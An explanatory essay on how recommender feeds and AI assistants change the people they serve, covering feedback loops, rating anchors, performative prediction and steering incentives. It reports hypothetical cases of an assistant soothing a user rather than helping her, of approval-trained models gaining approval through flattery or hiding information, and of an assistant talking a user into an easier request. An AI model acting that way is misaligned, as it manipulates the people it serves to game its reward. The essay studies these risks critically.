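# How adaptive systems change the people they serve, and why they may favour people who are easier to serve

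## A system that learns from the person it serves

An adaptive system is software that changes how it treats a person according to that person's behaviour or feedback. News and video feeds are the most familiar examples. Others include interfaces that rearrange themselves around a user's habits and chatbots that companies train on users' ratings. People also pick up interests, habits and expectations from the system and then respond to it differently, so they change while the system is learning about them. Researchers in machine learning, economics and philosophy study this two-way adjustment, particularly the concern that a system whose score depends on serving people well might score higher by making them easier to serve.

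Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, start with a news feed scored on how accurately it predicts what readers will click. The score can rise because the feed gets better at predicting clicks, which is learning, or because it changes its readers into people whose clicks are easier to predict, which is steering. "Auto-induced distributional shift" means any change in a system's incoming data that the system itself caused. The paper treats steering by a news feed as a form of cheating, because the designers wanted the feed to learn about its readers, but the score counts every correct prediction, including those that steering made easier.

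### One turn of the loop

A reader opens her feed and sees a story about a fight over her city's school budget. She clicks and reads half of it. The system records the click, and perhaps the ninety seconds she stayed, and its next update raises its estimate of how likely she is to click on school-budget stories. But reading the story has also changed her. She now knows who the two sides are and may have taken one, so tomorrow's headline about the same fight will mean more to her than it would have yesterday. Her actual likelihood of clicking has risen along with the system's estimate.

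Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, describe the same cycle for feeds and AI assistants. A service records what a user does, estimates from this what she is like, and changes what it shows her. Her reaction then influences what the service shows her afterwards, and may also influence what she goes on to choose. Training data completes the cycle across a whole service. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) notes that the outputs of a recommender system (software that picks which items to show people) shape behaviour, which then trains the next version of the model.

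Krueger and colleagues built a toy news feed in which the top article affects the reader in two ways. It raises her interest in its topic, whatever the topic. Her loyalty, meaning how likely she is to use the service, also rises or falls with her interest in the article. The researchers built both effects into the model, so it can't show that real readers behave this way. They had some grounds for the first effect, because people who have seen a fake news story once tend to find it more accurate afterwards. The model does make clear that "the users changed" can mean either that a person's interests shifted or that some readers left.

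All this makes the system's records hard to interpret. Say the feed guesses right about our reader 60% of the time in January and 80% in June. It may have learned what she likes, she may have changed for reasons of her own, such as her child starting school, or five months of school-budget stories may have made her interested in school budgets. The graph would look the same in all three cases. Ashton and Franklin (2022) point out in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that it becomes difficult to know which of these happened when a system keeps retraining.

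### Reward, policy and horizon

In machine learning, *reward* is the number that a system is trained to increase. For the feed, it could be a point for each correct prediction, as in the opening case, or a point for each click. The examples below assume a point for each click, which is closer to commercial practice.

A *policy* is the rule the feed uses to pick the next article based on what it has recorded. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) describe a typical version in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. The record, or "state", might be a table of the reader's clicks on each category of article over the last hour, the last six hours, the last day and so on. The policy takes in this table, which doesn't include her reasons for clicking, and outputs one or more articles.

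*Reinforcement learning* trains a system by trial and error. The feed shows articles, readers click on some of them, and the training procedure adjusts the policy towards the choices that brought more clicks, without anyone having to specify how to get them.

The *horizon* is how many steps count. With a horizon of H, training maximises the expected value of

R₀ + R₁ + … + R_{H−1},

where R₀ is the reward for the article on screen now, R₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. Designers often shrink later rewards as well, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a click t articles from now counts for γᵗ of a click today. At γ = 0.9, a click ten articles away is worth about a third of a click now. A *myopic* system has a horizon of one, and only the present article matters.

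Suppose the feed can lead with either a celebrity story or an explainer on the school budget. Our reader clicks the celebrity story with probability 0.3, and it doesn't change her. She clicks the explainer with probability only 0.1, but the headline alone gets her following the budget fight, and from then on she clicks each article she sees with probability 0.4. A myopic policy picks the celebrity story. Over three articles, the two plans tie at 0.9 expected clicks each. Over ten, the explainer wins by 3.7 to 3.0. The explainer isn't sinister, and she may be glad of it. But its effect on her counts toward the feed's objective only if the horizon is long enough to include her later clicks.

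Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), at Google Research, wrote that most practical recommenders of any importance still optimised for the short term. The code that X (2026) has published for its "For You" feed seems to take a similar approach. A model predicts the probability that a user will take each of fifteen actions on a post, including liking, replying, clicking, lingering, blocking the author and reporting. The post's score is the weighted sum of those probabilities, with negative weights on actions like blocking and reporting.

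Pinterest, the image-sharing site, has moved towards optimising for longer-term engagement. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, define the ideal reward as whether the user comes back and is active within a set period, discounted and summed as above. That signal is sparse and late, and it's hard to credit to any one recommendation. So the deployed system relies on earlier signals, such as saving an image or browsing deeper from one image to the next. Some actions count against a recommendation, such as opening an image and abandoning it within a second.

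### Wanting, clicking and rating

The reader's *preferences* are what she wants or values. Her *behaviour* is what she does: clicking, scrolling past, closing the app. Her *feedback* is any judgement she gives, such as a star rating or a tap on "not interested". The feed can infer her preferences only from her behaviour and feedback, and any of the three can change while the others stay the same.

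Say she wants to understand city politics and thinks celebrity gossip is a waste of her time. She clicks mostly council stories and occasionally gossip, and when the feed asks for ratings, she gives council stories four stars and gossip one. Then, during a bad month at work, she is tired in the evenings and clicks gossip half the time. She still gives it one star and still wishes she were reading about the council, so only her behaviour has changed. Now suppose she has an ordinary month, but the company redesigns the rating screen so that it starts at five stars, and she can't be bothered to correct it. This changes her feedback but not what she wants or clicks.

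A change in preferences alone is awkward because it may not show up in the record. Over a year, she might stop wanting to understand the council and start wanting to see the other side humiliated, yet still click the same stories and give them the same four stars.

Kasirzadeh and Evans give an example with two students, Alice and Bob, who see the same three articles about student politics and click all three. Alice clicks because she cares about politics, and Bob because his friends are in the cover photos. Their clicks don't distinguish them until the feed shows them an article on federal politics, which Alice is more likely to click.

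Economists have long inferred preferences from choices, a method called revealed preference. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips to show how this inference can fail. The host who refills the bowl may be delighting the guest, or may be making things worse for someone who hoped it would go away. In the paper's model of a feed, an impulsive self takes the next item with probability p, and after each item there is a probability q that the reflective self still wants more. Sessions get longer when q rises, which is good for the user, but also when p rises, which may well not be. A platform therefore can't tell from session length alone which has risen, even if it cares only about its users' happiness.

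Revealed preference still has some merit. In that model, longer sessions do mean happier users if impulse plays no part. According to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), systems that used ratings were also worse at predicting behaviour, which gave the industry a good practical reason to move away from them if predicting behaviour was the goal.

Some evidence suggests that the gap is large. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), people chose values to rank their feeds by, and the resulting order was uncorrelated with that of their usual engagement-ranked feed. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who wanted high-quality news but often engaged with low-quality posts. They selected people who had this gap, so the interviews can't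 establish how common it is. Still, only four volunteers dropped out of the study because they didn't show a gap, while 34 showed one.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects decades of research suggesting that what people say they want is an imperfect guide to their preferences. People have urges, goals, identities and values that can conflict. After choosing something, they often come to value it more. Their answers also depend on how they are asked. For example, a medical treatment attracts more support when its description gives survival rates than when it gives death rates. So a rating screen itself slightly influences the person using it. *Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) argues that research on recommender systems has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate.

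### What makes a user easier to serve

A user is easier to serve when the system can get more reward from her for the same effort or skill. This can happen in several ways, and a user who is easier to serve in one way may not be in another.

Our reader can become more predictable. If she clicks on half the council stories she sees, the feed can predict her clicks on them only half the time. If she clicks on nine in ten, it can be right nine times in ten with no better model of her. Ashton and Franklin credit the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general point that a recommender can predict its users better by making them more predictable. But which readers are easy to serve depends on the reward. A reader who never clicks is perfectly predictable, so she is ideal for a feed rewarded for accuracy, but she earns nothing for a feed rewarded per click.

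The person using the system can become easier to please. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which another Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant is trained to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries raises that more than encouraging good habits does. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it. A news reader has changed in the same way if she used to close thin rewrites of press releases and now finishes them contentedly.

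A preference can also be easier to satisfy because there is more content for it, as Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) note in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. An enthusiast for medieval bridges may run out of new articles early in the week, and becomes much easier to serve if her interests drift towards celebrities. Strong tastes also produce more engagement than weak ones in the paper's model, where the engagement from an item is the product u·x of the user's preferences u and the item's features x. A user whose tastes are twice as strong therefore yields twice the engagement from the same well-matched article.

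A user who is less likely to leave brings in more reward by staying, and companies closely track whether users stay. *SWIM* (2026) describes a week-long test of a new ranking component on Kuaishou, a video app with over 400 million daily users. Time in the app rose by 0.351% and a seven-day retention measure by 0.048%. Better videos would produce increases like these, but so would videos that people find harder to stop watching.

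Finally, she may stop noticing faults. The evidence for this is thin and concerns chatbots rather than feeds. Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest that training a language model on people's approval may lead it to win that approval through flattery, an authoritative tone or hiding information. Similarly, the news reader might stop checking whether a story supports its headline, and a bad article would then do less harm to the feed's results.

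None of this means that the user is better off, though she may be. The reader who took up city politics is more predictable and more loyal, and she may also be a better-informed voter. Li and colleagues stress that a change in a user isn't in itself evidence of harm, since advice is often meant to change people. Anyone who alleges harm has to name the bad outcome and examine its connection to the system. But the system's reward usually doesn't measure whether the user is better off. Carroll and colleagues observe in their 2022 paper that a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still do well by standard engagement metrics, so long as the user stayed engaged.

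There are three questions to answer. Does this happen to real people, or mostly in toy models? When it does, what makes it wrong, given that teachers and friends change people too? Can anyone write an objective that rewards a system for serving people without rewarding it for changing them? The obvious candidate is an objective fixed to what a user wanted when the system learned her tastes, but *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that a system tied to people's past preferences becomes more misaligned as the world around them changes.

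## How ordinary adaptation changes users without aiming to

A system that shows someone articles and adjusts to her clicks will change her a little, whatever its objective. Asking for her opinion may change her too. The mechanisms are ordinary, and most would operate even if the change did not help the system meet its objective.

### Two ways for the data to shift

Most machine learning methods assume that the data a system receives in use will resemble the data it was trained on. A *distributional shift* is any departure from that assumption, and an auto-induced shift is one that the system causes. Krueger and colleagues contrast this with a crash-prediction model that is trained on summer data and then used when roads are snowy. In that case the snow causes the shift, not the model.

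An auto-induced shift can take two forms. Let x be the system's representation of a user and y be what she does. In a *covariate shift*, P(x) changes, which for a feed means that the mix of people using it changes. An outlet that publishes inflammatory stories may attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones, so its audience becomes more extreme even if nobody changes their mind. In a *concept shift*, P(y|x) changes, so the same person responds differently to the same kind of article. Our reader's new habit of clicking on school-budget stories is a concept shift.

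A company can see the same improvement in a summary statistic whether it loses some of its users or changes them. Suppose a feed has 100 readers. Half click on 80% of the angry headlines they see and half click on 40%, so the average is 60%. If 25 of the less interested readers quit, the average among those who remain rises to about 67%. It would rise to about the same level if everyone stayed and the less interested half began clicking on 53%.

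Neither form is bad in itself. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions. When it works, drivers brake, and the crashes it predicted don't happen. The system has changed its own data and made its predictions false, as its designers wanted. The paper also gives a harmful example from medicine. In one dataset, asthmatic patients appeared to be at lower risk from pneumonia because they had received more aggressive care. If doctors had taken the prediction at face value and treated these patients less aggressively, they would have removed the reason for the low risk. The two cases differ in whether the change serves the purpose people had for the system, which can't be judged from the size of the shift.

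### When interest and exposure feed each other

Concept shift gets more worrying when it compounds, with each click bringing more of the same topic and each exposure making the next click more likely. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, built a mathematical model of this loop to find out when it grows without limit.

In their simulations, a number μ represents the user's interest in an item or a category of items. She clicks on it with probability 1/(1 + e^−μ), so an interest of zero means an even chance. Each time the feed shows her item a, her interest in it moves by a step δ:

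μ_{t+1}(a) = μ_t(a) + δ(a) if she clicks, and

μ_{t+1}(a) = μ_t(a) − δ(a) if she doesn't.

The user's interest in topics the feed leaves out does not change. When the feed shows her a topic, clicking raises her interest in it by δ and not clicking lowers it by δ, where δ is positive. If she clicks with probability p, her interest changes on average by pδ − (1 − p)δ, or (2p − 1)δ. Her interest in a topic she clicks on six times in ten rises by an average of 0.2δ per showing, and in one she clicks on nine times in ten, by 0.8δ. If she clicks less than half the time, each showing tends to lower her interest further. Small initial leanings therefore grow, and they grow faster as they get larger.

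A simpler version, without chance, makes the condition for running away easy to see. Each showing turns the old interest into

μ_{t+1} = (1 + k)μ_t + b,

where k measures how strongly interest feeds on itself and b is a constant push. There is a resting point at −b/k, where a showing changes nothing. Take k = 0.5 and b = −0.5, which puts the resting point at 1, and give the feed two readers who start on either side of it.

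| Showings so far | Reader who starts at 1.2 | Reader who starts at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1.45 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 1.68 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 2.01 | −0.01 |

Each showing multiplies the distance from the resting point by 1.5. On the same curve as above, the readers' click rates start at 77% and 69%, which a feed might have difficulty telling apart. After four showings, they are 88% and 50%.

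If k is −0.5 and b is 0.5, the resting point is still 1, but interest now moves towards it. Someone who starts at 3 goes to 2, then 1.5, then 1.25, as people do when they get a bit tired of something. In general, interest settles when k is between −2 and 0. It runs to extremes when k is above 0 or below −2, unless the user starts exactly at the resting point. (Below −2 she would swing between keenness and aversion, more violently each time, which is hard to picture in a newspaper reader.)

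Jiang and colleagues also prove results for the case where interest moves partly by chance. They call interest *strongly degenerate* if it goes to plus or minus infinity and stays away. This is certain if, among other conditions, the steps are limited in size and, once interest is far enough out, the average step points further outward by at least some fixed amount. They call interest *weakly degenerate* if its distance from the starting point eventually exceeds every bound, even if it keeps coming back. A reader's interest could be lukewarm nearly all the time, with extreme swings at very long intervals, and still be weakly degenerate. So the paper's conclusion that interests degenerate "under very mild conditions" is less alarming than it sounds, and the strong version requires interest to reinforce itself.

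The model can't establish whether real interests do that, which is an empirical question. Nobody observes μ directly, as the paper acknowledges. The model also treats a user's interest in each item as independent of her interest in the others, although in practice an evening she spends on school budgets is one she can't spend on something else.

### What the system does to the speed

If an interest has these runaway dynamics, the feed speeds the process up or slows it down. Jiang and colleagues simulated five recommenders, each choosing five items at a time from a pool of 100, over 5,000 steps. The user's interests drifted fastest when the recommender had information on which items would move them most and always served those items. Drift was second fastest when the recommender had perfect information on her current interests and served her favourites. It was slower under two standard learning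 algorithms and slowest under a recommender that picked items at random. Under all but the random recommender, both the items served and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five.

The second of those recommenders is the troubling one, because it does what engineers ordinarily try to do. It uses accurate information about what the user likes now to recommend things she likes. It does not try to forecast or influence what she will like later, yet her interests drift faster than they do under the two learning algorithms, which have to estimate her tastes from her clicks.

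Exploration, which means occasionally showing items other than the current favourites, has a mixed effect. When the researchers added a little random noise to the perfectly informed recommender, the drift accelerated. Without noise, the recommender had kept serving the user's initial top five items. With some noise, it found items whose appeal grew faster, and then kept serving those. As the researchers increased the noise further, the drift slowed. A company that adds a small amount of exploration to reduce its feed's influence on people's interests could therefore increase that influence.

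Enlarging the pool helps more reliably, provided it keeps growing. If the pool is finite, the system must keep showing at least one item forever, and the user's interest in that item may drift without limit. A bigger fixed pool slows the learning algorithms only for a while, because they have more items to try. If new items keep arriving, the system can limit how often it shows any one of them. In the simulations, random recommendation stopped the drift when the pool grew with the square root of time, and an algorithm that always tries unseen items first nearly stopped it. The other learning algorithm needed five new items per step, as many as it was showing. The two perfectly informed recommenders kept driving interests outward at every growth rate tested. One kept serving the user's established favourites, and the other served whichever items, new or old, changed the user's interest fastest.

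Thousands of new articles appear every day, but whether that protects a news feed from this problem depends on what the reader's interest attaches to. If each new article about the school budget strengthens her interest in the school budget, what matters is the pool of topics, which grows slowly if at all.

### Learning from choices that the system shaped

A user's behaviour can also change even when her interests stay the same, because people choose from what they are shown. Treating those choices as evidence of taste leads to *algorithmic confounding*, in which the training data mix what users prefer with what earlier recommendations led them to pick.

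Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users whose preferences never change. In each round, every user picks the item with the highest score, which is her own estimate of its value multiplied by a weight for its position in the recommended list. The weight for the nth place is n^−0.8, which is 1 for first place and about 0.16 for tenth. A user will therefore pick the tenth item over the first only if she expects it to be more than six times as good. The recommender influences users through this weighting, which is plausible because people do click more on items near the top.

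The researchers compared four common kinds of recommender with two reference points, random order and an "ideal" ranking by each user's true preferences. They either trained each recommender once, after 50 rounds, or retrained it in every round after the tenth. To measure how alike users had become, they paired each user with the user the system rated most similar, then divided the number of items both had consumed by the number at least one of them had consumed. Two people who have each read ten articles, four of them the same, score 4/16, or 0.25. With six in common, they would score 6/14, or 0.43.

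People with similar tastes should end up reading similar things, and the comparison with the ideal ranking allows for this. When the recommenders were trained only once, users became slightly more alike than the ideal ranking would have made them, but the excess then faded. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one made users more alike than the ideal ranking would have, and the excess kept growing without a matching gain in how much users valued what they consumed. *T-RECS* (2021), a toolkit for simulating recommender systems, rebuilds this experiment and again compares training once with training repeatedly.

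Repetition matters because each round of training treats users' choices as evidence of their tastes, even when the previous model influenced those choices. Suppose two readers both pick an article about a celebrity divorce, largely because it was at the top of both their lists. The next model infers that they have similar interests and gives them more similar lists. Their picks from those lists then make the inference look better supported.

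Users who got less value relative to what the ideal ranking would have given them tended to be those whose behaviour had converged most with their nearest neighbour's. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with unusual tastes may lose out because the system's simplified picture of users fits them badly. But in a preliminary trial, reweighting the data to correct for confounding both reduced the excess similarity and raised the value to users.

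These results come from a simulation with invented preferences, so they show what confounding can do but not how much it does on any real service. Because the researchers held tastes fixed, the simulation cleanly separates behaviour from preferences. Anyone who saw only the click records would have wrongly concluded that tastes were converging.

### Finding out what people want

One remedy is to gather better information. A feed could show our reader an article about zoning to find out whether the topic interests her, but showing it can also change her interest. In the model of Jiang and colleagues, the change is the same whether the system shows the article to satisfy her interest or to test it. Asking her directly seems safer because it gives her no article to read, but questions and rating screens also have effects.

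Many services show users a predicted rating, such as "we think you'd give this 4.5 stars", and later ask for their own. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments that tested whether the prediction acts as an *anchor*, a number that pulls later judgements towards it.

In the first, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom. Some saw a prediction that they would rate it 1.5 out of 5, some saw a prediction of 4.5, and some saw none. The researchers had made up both numbers. Among people who saw a prediction before watching, the average rating was 3.48 with the high number and 2.78 with the low one, compared with 3.22 among people who saw no prediction. The gap between high and low was 0.71 standard deviations, a medium to large effect. It shrank to 0.16, too small to distinguish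 from chance, when the researchers described the system on screen as early in development and its prediction as tentative. People seem to have treated the number as information and discounted it when the source looked unreliable.

The second experiment used a real recommender and 197 new participants, who each watched a show they hadn't seen before. The researchers displayed the system's actual prediction, or raised or lowered it by 1.5 points. Ratings were 0.40 higher than the actual prediction in the raised group and 0.12 lower in the lowered group, a difference of 0.53 standard deviations. Showing the unaltered prediction had no detectable effect compared with showing nothing. In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes alongside predictions that the researchers had shifted by various amounts, and each point of shift moved the rating by about 0.35 points.

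In the first experiment, the displayed prediction had about the same effect on ratings when people saw it after the episode had finished, too late to change how much they had laughed. The prediction therefore probably influences how people turn an experience into a score. This is good evidence that displayed predictions distort feedback, but weaker evidence that they change what people enjoy. Because the experiments measured ratings immediately, they also can't show whether the influence lasts.

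However, distorted feedback is enough to mislead the system. Suppose our reader would have given an article three stars, but the system shows her a prediction of four. If the prediction shifts her rating as much as it did in the joke study, she gives the article about 3.35. The system's recorded error falls from 1 star to 0.65, even though its prediction of her original opinion is no more accurate. If it trains on the inflated rating, it will recommend similar articles with more confidence.

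*De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) concludes that correcting the ratings afterwards by algorithm is "very problematic", most likely because the size of the bias varies so much between users and items. It recommends avoiding the bias when collecting ratings, and reports that some interface designs do this better than others. Removing the number may not be enough. In *Non-numerical and social anchoring in consumer-generated ratings*, Oezcelik and Tolksdorf (2023) tested visual anchors without numbers and found that high anchors and anchors derived from other people's ratings both inflated participants' ratings. Low anchors made no difference, whereas the low prediction in the sitcom experiment had pulled ratings down. Whether high or low anchors have more effect evidently depends on the setting.

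### Questions that change the answer

Psychologists have also studied the *question–behaviour effect*, in which asking people about their intentions changes what they go on to do. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a study in which 26% of students who had answered questions about their intention to exercise reported exercising two months later, against 14% of those who had not. Across 116 published tests, the paper found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. The effect was larger for behaviour that was easy or socially desirable, and among students.

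The meta-analysis found little support for any of three theories of why this happens: that a question brings an existing attitude to mind, that it reminds people uncomfortably of the gap between what they do and what they think they should do, or that it leads them to rehearse the action mentally.

Later evidence suggests that the effect is much smaller, and perhaps absent in many settings. Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, pooled 43 randomised trials with about 104,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.06 standard deviations. They also found signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results. The six trials whose researchers had registered their plans in advance gave an estimate of −0.02, indistinguishable from zero, while the other 37 averaged 0.09. The preregistered trials deserve more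 weight, and on their evidence a feed that asks a reader once whether she means to follow local politics probably won't lead her to do so. All the trials measured health behaviour, mostly after a questionnaire or an interview, so they are weak evidence about an assistant that asks about someone's goals every morning.

A different body of research supports the claim that asking shapes *preferences*. Much of decision research favours the view that people often construct a preference when asked for it, from whatever the situation makes salient, rather than retrieve it from a stored ranking. Kanwal and Tran review this work on *constructed preferences*. People can express different preferences between the same options depending on whether they choose between them, rate them or price them. The order of survey questions also matters. These patterns would be hard to explain if people were retrieving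 their preferences from a fixed ranking.

This doesn't make preferences arbitrary, since someone who hates olives will say so however you ask. Kanwal and Tran note that choosing an option is most likely to change how people value it when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. This is a problem for adaptive systems because asking or experimenting is most useful when the user's preferences are unknown, and in many of those cases the user won't know them either. When our reader first sees a zoning article with a button for requesting more, she may have no view about zoning coverage. Pressing the button could give her one, and the system will record it as a preference she already had.

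### Change without an incentive

The random recommender in simulations by Jiang and colleagues shows most clearly that a system can change users without aiming to. It has no reward and no model of the user, and it doesn't learn from her clicks. The simulated user's interests still drift slowly, because she reacts to whatever she sees. Similarly, a number printed on a rating screen can shift people's answers whether or not any algorithm is rewarded for it.

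Even proof that a feed made its readers more partisan, more predictable or more alike would not show that it had learned to steer them, because ordinary learning also changes users. An investigator would need to know whether the system favours actions *because* they change people in ways that benefit it. One way to find out is to compare it with a system that has the same opportunities to influence users but can't benefit from the results. The toy news feed of Krueger and colleagues allows this sort of comparison, because interests shift under every training method and the experiment tests whether they shift more under some methods than others.

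The distinction also means that removing a system's incentive to change its users may not stop it from changing them incidentally, as Krueger and colleagues point out. A feed with no such incentive could still narrow its readers' interests, leaving them no better off than if it had one. The researchers nevertheless think that having no incentive either way is often better than having one to keep people's preferences as they are. A system rewarded for preserving preferences would have reason to resist changes that come from good arguments or new evidence, and our reader might never see the article that would have changed her mind about the school budget.

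## Why a person who is easier to serve can be worth more to the system

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), in *User maximization*, traces the incentive to where the user appears in the formula that a system maximises. Suppose designers want an AI to do what its user asks, and have it choose the policy π that makes success most likely. If i₀ is the instruction she has already given, the AI maximises

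P(the AI carries out i₀ | π).

The designers could instead write the formula around whatever instruction she ends up giving. That instruction depends on how the AI treats her, so call it i(π). The AI now maximises

P(the AI carries out i(π) | π).

The system can raise this second probability by getting her to ask for something easier. Yudkowsky's principle is that if a quantity depends on the user, telling an AI to optimise the quantity also tells it to optimise the user.

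Suppose she asks an assistant to plan a three-week trip for a family with two food allergies and a wheelchair. The assistant gets trips like this right half the time and package holidays right 95% of the time. Under the second formula, talking her into a package holiday raises the score from 0.5 to 0.95, although the assistant is no better at planning trips. Under the first formula, the package holiday scores zero because the assistant hasn't planned the trip she asked for.

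A feed that earns a point per click uses the second kind of formula, because the reader's clicks depend on her interests, and her interests depend in part on what the feed has already shown her.

### What changing a reader costs and earns

Suppose our reader clicks 40% of the items that the feed chooses well for her. The feed could instead show her ten items that go down badly, of which she clicks only 20%, but which shift her interests so that she clicks 70% of what comes afterwards. Over H items, serving her as she is earns 0.4H expected clicks. Steering her earns

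10 × 0.2 + (H − 10) × 0.7 = 0.7H − 5,

provided H is at least 10. The two are equal when 0.3H = 5, so steering wins once H exceeds about 16.7.

| Items that count (H) | Clicks from serving | Clicks from steering |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 17 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 40 | 65 |

Discounting later clicks has much the same effect as shortening the horizon. If the items go on indefinitely and a click on each counts γ times as much as a click on the one before, steering yields more discounted clicks than serving when γ¹⁰ is above 0.4, or γ is above about 0.91. At γ = 0.9, serving is slightly ahead, by 4.0 to 3.7. At γ = 0.95, steering is ahead, by 10.0 to 8.0.

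More generally, say it takes k items at click rate a to turn a reader who clicks at rate b into one who clicks at a higher rate c. Steering pays when

H > k(c − a)/(c − b).

If the ten items raised her click rate only from 40% to 45%, the horizon would have to exceed 50 items for steering to increase total clicks. If she clicked on the ten items as often as her usual ones, steering would lose no clicks and would gain them from the eleventh item on. The change doesn't have to be permanent either. In the original example, she could go back to her old interests after another seven items and the feed would still get more clicks than if it hadn't steered her.

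The sums are the same whether the ten items were opera reviews that taught her to love opera or quarrels she now can't leave alone.

### When the reward is accuracy

A feed that is rewarded for predicting clicks correctly can also gain from changing people. A prediction is *performative* if it influences the thing it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a platform that predicts a visitor will like a video and therefore displays it prominently, which makes her more likely to watch it. A prediction can also prevent what it predicts, as the collision warnings did by making drivers brake.

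Let θ stand for a model's settings, D(θ) for the population's data after the company deploys that model, and ℓ(θ; z) for the loss, or penalty for error, on a data point z. *Performative risk* is the expected loss on the population as it is after deployment:

PR(θ) = E_{z∼D(θ)}[ℓ(θ; z)].

The model appears twice, once as the thing making predictions and once as an influence on the people it makes them about. The company's existing data come from a time when some earlier model φ was in use. Write R(φ, θ) for the loss of the new model θ on the data that arose under φ. Then

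PR(θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)].

A company lowers the first term by learning. The term in brackets is how much the new model's loss changes once people respond to it, and a company can lower this term by steering people.

In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) compare learning alone with *ex-post optimisation*. Learning alone picks the model with the lowest loss on existing data, while ex-post optimisation picks the model with the lowest performative risk from the same set. Since the learned model is in that set, ex-post optimisation never results in a higher performative risk, provided the company finds the true minimum. To find it, the company has to know how people will respond to models it hasn't yet deployed. If it guesses wrong, it can end up with a higher risk than learning alone would have given.

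Squared error shows where the gap might come from. A click counts as 1 and no click as 0, and the loss is the squared difference between forecast and outcome. If our reader clicks half of all council stories and nothing in the feed's data indicates which ones, the best forecast is 0.5. That forecast is perfectly calibrated, but its average loss is 0.25. If she clicks 90% of them, a forecast of 0.9 is just as well calibrated, and its average loss is only 0.09.

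Suppose the old model forecasts 0.5, which is right for her. A new model forecasts 0.9, and the feed puts stories with high forecasts at the top. She then sees so much council news that she starts clicking 90% of it. On the old data, the new model's loss is 0.41, compared with 0.25 for the old model. After deployment, the new model's loss is 0.09. In the decomposition, the first term is 0.41 and the steering term is −0.32. A company that tests models on old records would reject the new model, but one that tries it on real users for long enough would keep it.

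How much a firm can gain this way depends on its *performative power*, which Hardt and colleagues define as the largest average change in people's data that the firm can bring about with any action open to it. If P is that power and L is how sharply the loss can respond to a change in the data, they prove that

PR(learned model) ≤ PR(best model) + 4LP.

A firm that can barely move its users therefore has little to gain from steering them and might as well stick to learning.

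Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe how repeated retraining on fresh data can settle on a *stable* model, one that is optimal for the data it produces itself. This is certain to happen if the loss is well behaved and people respond mildly enough to changes in the model. But a stable model doesn't necessarily have the lowest performative risk. If a forecast of 0.5 leaves our reader clicking half the time, the new data will match the forecast and retraining won't change it, even though a forecast of 0.9 would have made her more predictable.

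Steering can also make it harder for a company to keep learning, because the people it has changed may not represent everyone else. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider a model trained on a sample of people who have already reacted to the company's earlier predictions. They prove an upper limit on how much worse that model can perform than the best one for the whole population. Part of the limit grows with (m/n)^(1/p), where m of the n people in the sample changed and p, which is at least 1, depends on how the distance between datasets is measured. A bigger sample reduces the limit to zero only if the share of people who changed also shrinks to zero.

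The paper illustrates this with records of 60,147 German residents who had lost their jobs. Within 14 days, 1,816 of them (3%) had changed in at least one recorded respect. If a risk model were retrained on this group, its error in the wider population would, with 95% confidence, exceed its error on the sample by at most 0.30 units. The 3% who changed account for 0.29 of that limit, and ordinary sampling error accounts for 0.01.

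These guarantees cover the worst case, in which the people in the sample behave as predicted and the rest of the population does not, so actual errors may be much smaller. Steered users may well be easier to predict, as our reader was, but the company loses its assurance that anything it learned from them holds for other people.

### From action to preferences to reward

These examples used invented numbers. A diagram of what affects what can sometimes show whether an incentive is possible before anyone has the numbers. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use diagrams with a node for the system's decision, nodes for facts about the world and a node for the reward, joined by arrows from causes to effects. For a feed, one path through the diagram is

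action → preferences → clicks → reward.

A system has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if it can affect its reward by affecting that variable. To test for one, imagine that the system could pick an action d purely for its effect on the variable X, with everything else left as it is under the optimal policy. If the choice could make a difference to the expected reward, there is an incentive. In symbols, the condition is

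E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U]

for every optimal policy, where U is the reward and U_{X_d} is the reward if X takes the value that d would have given it. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a directed path from the decision through X to the reward.

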